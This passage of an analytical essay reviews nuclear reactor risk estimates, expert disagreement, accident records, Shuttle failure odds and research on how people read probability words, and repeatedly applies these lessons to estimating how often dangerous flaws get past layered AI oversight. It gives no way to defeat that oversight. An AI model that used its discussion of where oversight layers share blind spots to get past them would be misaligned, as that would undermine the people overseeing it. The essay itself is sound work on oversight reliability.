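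The effect on the whole shutdown system was much smaller. In 659 reactor-years of experience, NRC staff knew of one such system that was found inoperable, during a test in Germany. The reviewers used this to calculate a failure rate of about 6 in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate. When data were this scarce, they preferred upper and lower bounds to a single figure, as long as the bounds were narrow enough to be useful.

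The reviewers also doubted that Rasmussen's team had shown the risk from fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error to be negligible. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The builders had broken rules for separating the cables of backup systems. At the worst point, after five and a half hours, the last four relief valves had stopped working and the only source of cooling water was a small pump meant for another purpose, but the crew repaired the valves in time.

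Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire and estimated a 1 in 300 chance that it would have led to a core melt. Part of the calculation treated the valve failures as random, which implied a 63 percent chance that they would have occurred earlier, when the reactor needed more cooling. The valves had actually stopped because frequent use emptied the air tank they shared. Lewis and colleagues compared this to a car that has gone 250 miles on a tank of gas. The same formula would give it a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

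Other errors probably made the risk look too high. The Browns Ferry crew had saved the reactor by improvising, but the study gave little credit for this kind of adaptability outside its analysis of that fire. The study's team had also carried over cautious assumptions from licensing practice. The reviewers had no way to weigh these errors against those in the opposite direction, so they wouldn't say whether the estimate was too high or too low.

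The government had received a similar warning four years earlier. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), the agency's regulatory staff objected mainly to the evidence for the precision of the draft study's results. They complained that the draft gave uncertainty ranges for its risk results without any calculation to support them. They also wanted the analysis of common-cause failure to include design and manufacturing errors, and considered the treatment of earthquakes too shallow to support its conclusions. But they agreed that the overall risk was very low, and they thought the estimated frequency of core melts was substantially too high.

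### What was wrong with the presentation

Lewis and colleagues judged the Executive Summary separately from the calculations. They called it a poor description of the report and found its tone soothing. They thought it interpreted the study for the public rather than telling decision-makers what the analysts found, as an executive summary normally does. They also thought the NRC should have issued any comparison with other risks as a separate document.

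Some of the study's faults would have remained even if every probability had been exact. Several outside reviewers had asked the team to label the charts "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities," but the team didn't, which Lewis and colleagues called an egregious case. The team also didn't act on reviewers' requests to mark more clearly where the curves for other hazards passed from recorded accidents to extrapolation, though neither change required new calculations.

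The summary did report the analysts' error bounds faithfully, stating the factor of five in the notes beneath the charts. Better wording could not have corrected those bounds, so the NRC could have published a flawless summary and still misled readers about how much anyone knew.

The main report was also hard to follow, which affected the quality of its risk estimate. It was nearly a foot thick with its appendices, and the reviewers found that tracing any calculation led them endlessly from one appendix to another. Outside experts therefore struggled to check it. One company's reviewer told the group that he and his colleagues had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version. In a response to critics, the study team wrote that radioactive strontium leaking through groundwater into a small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. Lewis and colleagues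 recalculated the concentration from the study's own figures and found that it would be ten times the limit.

They approved of the method itself. Fault-tree and event-tree analysis is just an application of logic, they argued, and the NRC should use it more widely to choose research topics, review old rules and evaluate new designs. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented in part. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. That experience then amounted to several hundred reactor-years without a core melt.

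### The statement of January 1979

Lewis and colleagues had expressed their conclusions mostly in words, and NRC officials soon disagreed about what the words meant. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), the transcript of a December meeting, records a staff member explaining that colleagues had been unable to agree on what the review said. People seemed to find in it the views they already held, so its qualitative judgments were as open to selective reading as the numbers it criticized. Commissioner John Ahearne thought Lewis had told them that the uncertainties were too large to use the numbers even in relative terms, while the staff thought the study could still be a helpful tool.

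The NRC settled the matter on January 18, 1979. In the statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and accepted that peer review had been inadequate. They no longer regarded the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. They also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisions, and gave the staff instructions that drew the line by type of use:

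- Staff could compare the study's overall results with other risks only if they showed how wide the uncertainty was.
- They could use the method to rank accident sequences or plant features, as long as the cases were similar enough that poor data would not spoil the comparison.
- They could estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem only with adequate data, and only if they could either quantify the uncertainty or support a deliberately cautious analysis.
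- They could not make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision, but could use them to compare alternative designs or requirements.

The statistics of rare joint failures would support these rules. The instruction about the principal basis for a decision has a separate rationale, since even a sound estimate can crowd out other considerations. It meant that no question could be decided on the study's numbers alone. The staff also had to send the Lewis report and the new statement to every known recipient of the study, and to check how far past licensing decisions had relied on it.

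The argument over what the study showed continued after the statement. On Lehrer's program a few days later, Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that the industry's claim to have proven reactors safe had been "demolished." John Taylor of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse replied that the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement and would now use the techniques more effectively. Lewis took neither side, saying that the review did not mean nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were."

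### The industry's reply

The electric utilities' research institute, EPRI, compared the Lewis review with its own earlier critiques. The two generally agreed, except on how to treat failures of the shutdown system and on whether the study's numbers were too high or too low, which Lewis and colleagues had declined to judge. EPRI concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. Applying those factors to the headline figure gives a most likely core-melt rate of about 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year and a worst case of about 1 in 5,000.

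Science Applications, Inc., which prepared this rebuttal, had worked on the Reactor Safety Study as a contractor, analyzing data and quantifying fault trees and event trees. It was therefore not a disinterested judge of whether the study had erred on the safe side. Its arithmetic could still be right, and the AEC's regulatory staff had also thought the core-melt figure too high.

The industry's rebuttal also conceded that the study's stated precision was unjustified. It found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, a larger figure than the critics had given. An error of a factor of 12 in the central estimate may be good news for a reactor owner, but it is outside the factor of five that the study claimed. The two sides still disagreed about the direction of the error, which only a long record of reactor operation could test.

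### Three Mile Island

*The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history that Wellock wrote for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as dead "for two months" after the January 1979 statement. One official recalled that the decision had a chilling effect on the staff, even though the commissioners had told them to use the method more. Then, on March 28, 1979, an accident involving a leaking valve and misled operators destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

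Rasmussen's team had never analyzed the Three Mile Island plant, but it had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a core melt. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC gave these problems too little priority in both its research and its regulation. The agency had promoted the study's comparison of reactor risks with other dangers, which was its most doubtful result, and had made too little use of its ranking of weaknesses.

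This success is only modest evidence for the ranking, because "small leaks and human error" is a broad category and only a single accident fell into it. Still, the ranking was specific enough to contradict the prevailing emphasis on large pipe breaks. The AEC staff who reviewed the draft in 1974 had found it noteworthy that the accidents at the center of recent controversy were not the dominant ones. An agency that acted on the ranking would have paid more attention to small leaks and to how operators respond to them, whether the true core-melt rate was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 240,000.

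The accident was much weaker evidence about the headline figure, since one event is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. It did show how much the public version of the study differed from the analysis. The study had found that a core melt would most likely cause no early deaths, and the accident severely damaged a reactor core without causing any. But people who remembered only the meteor comparison had reason to expect no serious accident of any kind for a million years.

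High-level commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and the method gradually came back into use. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was describing it as important for licensing reviews, safety requirements, new reactor designs and the choice of research and inspection priorities. Wellock thinks it helped that analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could concentrate on making them safer.

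## How estimates compare with each other and with accident records

Only a long record of reactor operation could show whether the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt figure was too high or too low. A quicker way to check any such figure is to have several competent teams estimate the same risk. If their answers differ a thousandfold, most of them must be badly wrong, even if nobody knows which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because the teams may share a mistake.

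### Three early disagreements

When something routine goes wrong at a reactor, such as a loss of the water supply to its boilers, the control rods should shut it down. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisory committee, estimated that this would fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and the AEC's staff used the same figure. Such faults happened about once a year at each plant, so at that rate a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have about one failed shutdown a year. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance of failure at about one in 400 trillion. Wellock writes that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, considered this "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities."

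The two figures differ by a factor of about 400 billion. Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect present in every backup, and such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. It is hard to get a figure close to General Electric's without assuming that common-cause failures don't happen. Four devices that each fail once in 4,500 attempts would produce almost exactly that figure if they failed independently. If 1 percent of failures disabled all four, the probability of losing all four would be about one in 450,000, nearly a billion times higher.

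Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The Lewis review later calculated about 6 in 100,000 from operating experience. Compared with that estimate, the AEC staff's figure was too high by a factor of about 17, and General Electric's was too low by a factor of about 25 billion.

The unpublished update of WASH-740 had run into a similar problem a few years earlier. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, used the short operating record to conclude that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second estimate, which combined judgment with failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per reactor-year. The two estimates don't conflict, because the first was only an upper limit. But for 1,000 reactors, that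 limit allowed two major accidents a year, while even the highest figure in the second estimate implied one every 100,000 years. The regulatory staff understandably found the estimates useless.

### Many teams, one plant

These early analysts had little data and no settled method. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, began testing how much better later analysts could do by giving teams from industry, government and research the same real system to analyze. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, lists four exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human error and whole accident sequences.

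The exercise on common-cause failure is the closest of the four to the problem of estimating a joint miss rate. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams tried to identify, model and quantify dependent failures in the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), by one participating contractor, warns of two errors that analysts can make when they apply data to a system with a different number of backups, both of which lead to extremely pessimistic results. For instance, an analyst might learn from records of paired pumps that one failure in ten disables both, and then assume that one failure in ten would disable all four pumps in a larger group. Similarly, anyone who measured how often two AI evaluators miss the same flaw and applied the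 result to five evaluators would risk greatly overstating the chance that all five miss it.

For the exercise on human error, the Joint Research Centre recruited fifteen teams from eleven countries, according to Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*. They estimated how often workers at a German reactor would make mistakes during routine tests of the feedwater system, and how operators would cope with a loss of outside power. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, describe how the organizers tried to find out where the teams' disagreements came from. They ran the test-procedure task in three stages:

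- Each team worked in its own way. The teams divided the task into such different pieces that nobody could really compare their answers.
- The organizers then specified two particular errors and told the teams to use mainly two prescribed methods. The estimates were still widely spread.
- Finally, they defined a single error, failing to notice that a valve had not closed properly, and did all the analysis except for the probability. The spread shrank, but considerable differences remained.

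In the last stage, teams using the same method sometimes took their figures from different tables, or from different entries in the same table. Boring and colleagues conclude that even without the differences in modeling, the estimates were often several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart.

They also criticize the exercise for comparing single figures without their uncertainty ranges, which might have overlapped even where the central figures differed. The objection is fair, but ranges may not have helped much. In an early Ispra exercise on system reliability, the error ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread among the teams' central estimates, so each team was more certain of its answer than the disagreement among teams justified.

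This finding comes from *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), the final report of a later project, ASSURANCE. From 1998 to 2001, seven teams analyzed a site that stored ammonia, a toxic gas, in one large refrigerated tank and ten smaller pressurized ones. They visited the site together, received the same documents and saw the answers to each other's questions. Six of the teams estimated how often each accident on a shared list would happen. Some of the results follow.

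| Accident | Lowest estimate, per year | Highest estimate, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in a truck unloading arm | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 | 25,000 |
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| Rupture of a pressurized tank | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 77,000 | 26 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 12 |

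The ratios are themselves uncertain. A summary table at the end of the same report gives a ratio of only 6 for the 10-inch pipe, though still 14,000 for the truck unloading arm.

Much of the disagreement arose because the teams made different assumptions about what they were estimating. For one feed pipe, they assumed lengths from 10 meters to 1,000 meters. One team assumed that the 10-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. Some teams took different failure rates from the same database. Careful definitions would remove part of this spread, so anyone asking several groups to estimate a joint miss rate would need to say exactly what counts as a dangerous flaw. But the last stage of the Ispra exercise suggests that a good deal of the spread would remain.

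The spread mattered for some decisions and not for others. A planner keeping homes out of the area where a burst pressurized tank could kill would have drawn the boundary at 570 meters using one team's estimate and at 3,800 meters using another's. The teams also calculated how many people a once-in-100,000-years accident would affect. Their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000, all above the limit of 10, so every team judged the site unacceptable. The organizers had made this agreement more likely by inventing an unrealistically dense population around the plant. In a borderline case, a hundredfold disagreement could leave a regulator with estimates on both sides of the limit.

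### Tests against real operators

None of these exercises could show which team was right. Researchers can check estimates of human error by watching people work. Boring and colleagues describe a test by the psychologist Barry Kirwan, in which 30 analysts estimated the error rates for 30 tasks. Nearly all the true rates were known from plants or simulators. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a respectable result, but the errors were fairly ordinary ones, mostly in maintenance. The analysts were poor judges of their own accuracy, although they were underconfident as often as overconfident.

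In a larger study, fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with easy and hard versions of two emergencies in a reactor simulator at Halden, Norway: a leaking steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks, without seeing the results. The NRC published the final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study*, in 2014 (HRA stands for human reliability analysis). Even after the organizers discarded the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the remaining predictions typically spanned a factor of about 100 for the tube leak and a factor of 10 or slightly more for the loss of feedwater.

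The analysts tended to be too optimistic about the hardest tasks. In the hard version of the feedwater accident, broken instruments hid the falling water level, and 7 of the 10 crews with usable results failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Many analyst teams had predicted a lower failure rate, though most had put it above 10 percent. Some had assumed that a crew following the right written procedure no longer had to work out what was happening.

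Most teams followed the usual practice of assuming that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail again, and their estimates of what would happen next were too pessimistic. All seven crews that had missed the first deadline started the cooling in time to prevent core damage. They had received new information in the meantime, and the standard way of modeling dependence gave this too little weight. Seven crews are too few to show that such failures are rare, but their results show that analysts can't assume how dependent two human failures are just because the same people are involved.

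In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Dang and colleagues found that methods based on searching for specific ways crews might fail gave richer accounts of what could go wrong than methods based on scoring general factors, such as stress and training. But analysts sometimes identified the right problems and still estimated their probabilities poorly. One team did much better on the second accident after learning how its predictions for the first had turned out, a kind of feedback that AI overseers rarely get.

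### Whether rankings agreed better than totals

In the ASSURANCE project, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident, and four of them ranked a break in the arm that unloads ships as the most likely. The teams agreed less about the accidents in between. One team ranked a break in the truck unloading arm second, while another considered at least six other accidents more likely.

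Even a large error can leave a ranking intact if it is about the same size for every item. This seems to be roughly what happened in ASSURANCE, where one team gave the highest estimate for nine of the eleven common accidents. Its figures may have been far too high, but they were too high for nearly every accident. At Halden the errors were less regular. The same method could give some of the highest failure probabilities for one task and some of the lowest for another, and the methods did not rank the tasks consistently. Pooling the predictions helped somewhat, as the combined predictions put the four hardest tasks in the tube-leak accident in the right order.

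Rankings were less accurate than estimates of the overall error rate in a smaller experiment that Boring and colleagues describe. The psychologist Bernhard Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under twelve combinations of workload, incentives and information. The average error rate was 2.9 percent, and two standard methods came fairly close, with estimates of 3.7 percent and, depending on an adjustment, 1.6 or 2.4 percent. But when judges ranked the twelve conditions by difficulty, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judges were not experts, so the result may understate how well professional analysts would do, but it does show that rankings need checking too.

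Despite its absurd shutdown figure, General Electric was right about another point in the early nuclear disputes. It argued in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident, as later happened at Three Mile Island.

The seventh ASSURANCE team produced the most awkward result for supporters of qualitative judgment. It counted the independent faults needed to cause each accident, which amounts to counting barriers, instead of estimating frequencies. It agreed with four of the other teams that a rupture of the refrigerated tank was among the least likely accidents. But it ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely, though all the others considered it least likely, and a break in the ship unloading arm among the least likely, though most of the others ranked it first. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method for ignoring how strong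 each barrier was.

Nobody compared either ranking with actual accidents at the site, and the six teams that agreed used similar methods and some of the same data. Still, the objection to counting barriers is sound whichever ranking was better. It applies equally to a policy that requires three layers of AI oversight regardless of how good each one is. It is weaker against criteria that cover the quality of each layer and what the layers have in common.

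### Learning from near misses

Core-damage accidents are so rare that researchers have looked for evidence in less serious events. The Lewis review had recommended using operating experience more, and the NRC responded with a program to study accident precursors, which are events that could have led to severe core damage if more had gone wrong. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, reviewed the reports American plants filed from 1969 to 1979 and identified 52 significant events. They estimated the probability that each event would have led to severe core damage, and used these probabilities to rank the events and to estimate how often such damage would occur.

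Suppose that in 500 reactor-years there were ten near misses, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage. Together they count as a tenth of an accident, which gives a rate of one accident per 5,000 reactor-years. Adding one event that did damage the core, which counts as a whole accident, raises the rate to about one per 450.

An NRC summary of the study gives a range of 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. This range was roughly 30 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt estimate, and it caused controversy. The events that contributed most to it were the Three Mile Island accident, the fire at Browns Ferry, and a failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California that left the operators without many of their instruments.

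The figure was high largely because the count stopped in the year of an accident, which makes any rate look high. American reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years by 1979, so Three Mile Island alone was enough to produce a rate of this order. How much the other events added depended on the probabilities the analysts assigned them. Rasmussen's team had given the Browns Ferry fire a 1 in 300 chance of causing a core melt. An analyst who thought the chance was 1 in 3 would count the same fire a hundred times more heavily. Near misses provide more data, but an analyst needs a risk model to interpret them, so they can't serve as a fully independent test of risk models.

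The people who did this work were not fully independent either. Minarick and Kukielka worked for Science Applications, Inc., the contractor that had helped with the Reactor Safety Study and then prepared the industry's rebuttal of the Lewis review. The same company also produced *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), a critique of the precursor study. Different employees may well have reached their conclusions honestly and separately, but counting these reports as four independent checks would repeat the mistake that the Lewis review found in the control rod calculation.

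### Counting core-damage accidents

The world's power reactors have now run for around 20,000 reactor-years, long enough for a rough test of the 1975 estimate. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been about one. Three accidents have destroyed five reactors at commercial plants: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Some counts also include smaller accidents in which part of the fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

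The table shows how much the choice matters. It assumes about 5,000 reactor-years for the United States, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals for a constant accident rate.

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents that destroyed reactors, worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Reactors destroyed, worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
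| The same, plus the three partial melts | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,300 |
| Reactors destroyed, United States only | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |

Rasmussen's figure of one in 20,000 is within the range if Fukushima is counted as one accident and outside it if Fukushima is counted as three. Counting reactors correctly measures how often a reactor melts, but the calculation then treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent, when one tsunami disabled all three reactors, so the range in the second row is too narrow. Counting accidents avoids that problem but doesn't show that a single cause can destroy several reactors at once.

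Critics and defenders of nuclear power also disagree about which reactors belong in the comparison. Rasmussen's team studied American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. Fermi 1 was an early fast breeder, and the Saint-Laurent reactors used gas cooling. Analysts estimating the risk of a new plant can reasonably leave out designs that nobody builds anymore, provided they also leave out those designs' years of safe operation. But if they find a reason to exclude each type of reactor after it has had an accident, the remaining record will never include any accidents.

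Operators and regulators also made many safety improvements after Three Mile Island, so an accident rate averaged over half a century may overstate the risk at today's plants. There have been too few accidents to measure how much difference the improvements made.

The American record is the fairest test of the 1975 study, and it fits the study's figure quite well. If core melts occurred once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years would be about 22 percent. At the industry's preferred rate of one in 240,000, the chance would be about 2 percent. The evidence therefore leans against the claim, left unresolved in 1979, that the study had greatly overstated the risk. It doesn't establish that Rasmussen's team was right, since a rate twenty times higher than the study's would also fit the record.

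Accident records cannot confirm much smaller figures. According to Wellock, the AEC's staff adopted an informal goal during the dispute over failed shutdowns of no more than one major accident in a million years of reactor operation, and no more than one in 10 million from any single cause. Even if no reactor had ever melted down, 20,000 reactor-years of operation would only support a claim that the rate was below about one in 6,700 reactor-years.

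### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle estimate could be judged much sooner, because NASA's managers had made a far bolder claim. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one in about 274 years.

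Challenger broke up on the program's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 at the failure rate the managers estimated and 22 percent at the engineers' rate. The program ended in 2011 after 135 missions and the loss of two shuttles, the second being Columbia in 2003. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights was about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39 percent at the engineers'.

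The engineers' figure is consistent with the shuttle's accident record, but so are many others. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk between about one in 560 and one in 19, and the risk was not constant, because NASA changed the shuttle and its procedures after each loss. The record was enough to discredit an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, but not to decide between estimates of one in 50 and one in 200.

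A joint miss rate for AI oversight could be tested in the same way. Suppose a developer claims that only one in 1,000 dangerous flaws gets past all three oversight layers, but two of the first 50 discovered had done so. If the claim were true, the chance of at least two such misses among 50 flaws would be about 1 in 840. Any missed flaws still undiscovered would make the claim look even worse.

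## Experiments on how people use numbers and words for risk

Even an accurate estimate can do harm if the person who acts on it misreads it. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a force of Cuban exiles about a 30 percent chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but they told President Kennedy in a written report only that the plan had "a fair chance of success." *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the report's author expected readers to understand "not too good," while Kennedy thought the odds were favorable. Researchers have tested for this kind of mistake and for the one that critics of numerical estimates worry about, in which a figure such as 2.1 percent looks more scientific than it is and makes officials bolder.

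### How readers interpret verbal probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, assigns official probability ranges to terms such as "very likely," which means more than 90 percent. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group had the IPCC's guide for translating the terms into probabilities, and the other saw the official range next to the term in every sentence. The table shows how many estimates fell within the official range.

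| Term | Official meaning | Word, with a separate translation table | Word and range together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, most participants put "very likely" at around 70 percent. Printing the range next to the word doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms, but most readings were still wrong, even when the sentence included "greater than 90%". Some participants may have been giving their own opinion of the climate. One of the researchers told FERN, in *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, that people's opinions affect how they read the terms.

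An IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for SciDev.Net, that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none "raised any serious objection." The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misread a word usually don't know it, as when Kennedy raised no objection to "a fair chance."

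Better definitions of probability terms help somewhat. Ho, Budescu and colleagues set the boundaries between terms according to how people use them (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, 2017). Around 40 percent of readings by British and Australian participants matched the new definitions, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's definitions. Giving numbers is a more direct remedy. In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone (*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, 2021).

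Words can make a rare event sound much more likely than the writer intended. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities of at most 1 percent. When Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in the UK what the phrase meant, the median answer was 5 percent and the average was 10 percent. If an institute used the phrase for a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a typical reader would take it to mean about 1 in 20.

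A writer can also influence readers by choosing between words that convey the same probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 UK residents read a scientist's forecast that called an event either "unlikely" or "a small possibility." Both groups put the event's probability at roughly 20 percent. But 97 percent of those who read "unlikely" explained the forecast with a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20 percent of the other group. Those who read "unlikely" were also about twice as likely to think that the scientist disagreed with colleagues. In a later experiment, a range of 10 to 33 percent led readers to focus on the possibility that the event would happen, much as "a small probability" did.

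A developer could therefore call the same remaining danger "unlikely" or "a small possibility," depending on whether it wanted a minister to prepare for it. The effect has limits, since the different wordings in that later experiment left participants about equally concerned. But Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers convey the probability more clearly.

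### Rating grids

Many organizations use a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings for likelihood and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that national and international standards had encouraged their use although little research had checked whether they improve decisions. He identified several problems, including risk inversion, in which the larger of two risks gets the lower rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells his example involving fuel leaks and an American military standard.

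Two invented AI flaws show how an inversion arises. Suppose a grid rates a yearly probability of 1 to 10 percent as medium and anything above that as high, and rates damage of $1 million to $10 million as medium. The overall risk is medium if both ratings are medium, and high if one is high and the other is medium.

| | Chance of misuse per year | Damage | Expected yearly loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
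| Flaw A | 9% (medium) | $9 million (medium) | $810,000 | Medium |
| Flaw B | 11% (high) | $1.1 million (medium) | $121,000 | High |

Flaw A is almost seven times as costly as flaw B, but a developer following the grid would fix flaw B first. The grid can put many pairs of risks in the wrong order because the medium square covers expected losses from $10,000 to $1 million, while the high square next to it starts at $100,000. Finer categories reduce this overlap but do not remove it.

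AI developers' verbal risk ratings have the same weakness when they combine likelihood and severity in this way. Diversity criteria avoid it if assessors describe what the layers have in common, but not if they grade each layer's staff, methods and funding as high, medium or low and combine the grades.

### What rounding loses

Some defenders of verbal judgment argue that forecasters can't tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent chance, so nothing is lost by using rough categories. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

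The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.4², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't. The researchers then rounded every forecast to the middle of its category and recalculated the scores. With three categories, for instance, a forecast of 95 percent becomes 83 percent. The table shows how much the average score worsened.

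| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Best 2 percent ("superforecasters") | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' averages, but their median loss was still 10 percent with seven categories and 55 percent with three. These results make a strong case against the three levels of confidence ("low," "moderate" and "high") used in many intelligence reports, but a much weaker one against seven well-defined terms. With the seven terms that US intelligence officially recommends, which cover unequal ranges, the average loss for all forecasters was only 0.7 percent. The true loss from using words is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that readers take each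 term to mean the middle of its official range, and the climate survey suggests they don't.

The results were different for forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. When the researchers rounded forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven equal categories, the median score for all forecasters improved by 0.5 percent, or by 7.5 percent under another scoring rule that penalizes mistaken near-certainty more heavily. Many people who wrote 1 percent would have done better to write 7. Superforecasters lost accuracy from rounding even here, so some people can make fine distinctions among small probabilities, but most of the volunteers apparently could not. This is direct evidence of false precision among small probabilities, the range where a joint miss rate would fall.

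### Whether numbers make officials bolder

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the fear that numbers encourage officials to take risks. They recruited 407 national security officials, mostly senior American military officers, and 3,017 people online. In the first of two experiments, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages from ISIS. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that there was a 65 percent chance. Participants then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

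Numbers made people more cautious or made no clear difference. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials read three scenarios, and their overall support was 0.10 lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Online participants' support was 0.45 lower with numbers. Numbers did not consistently increase support in any scenario.

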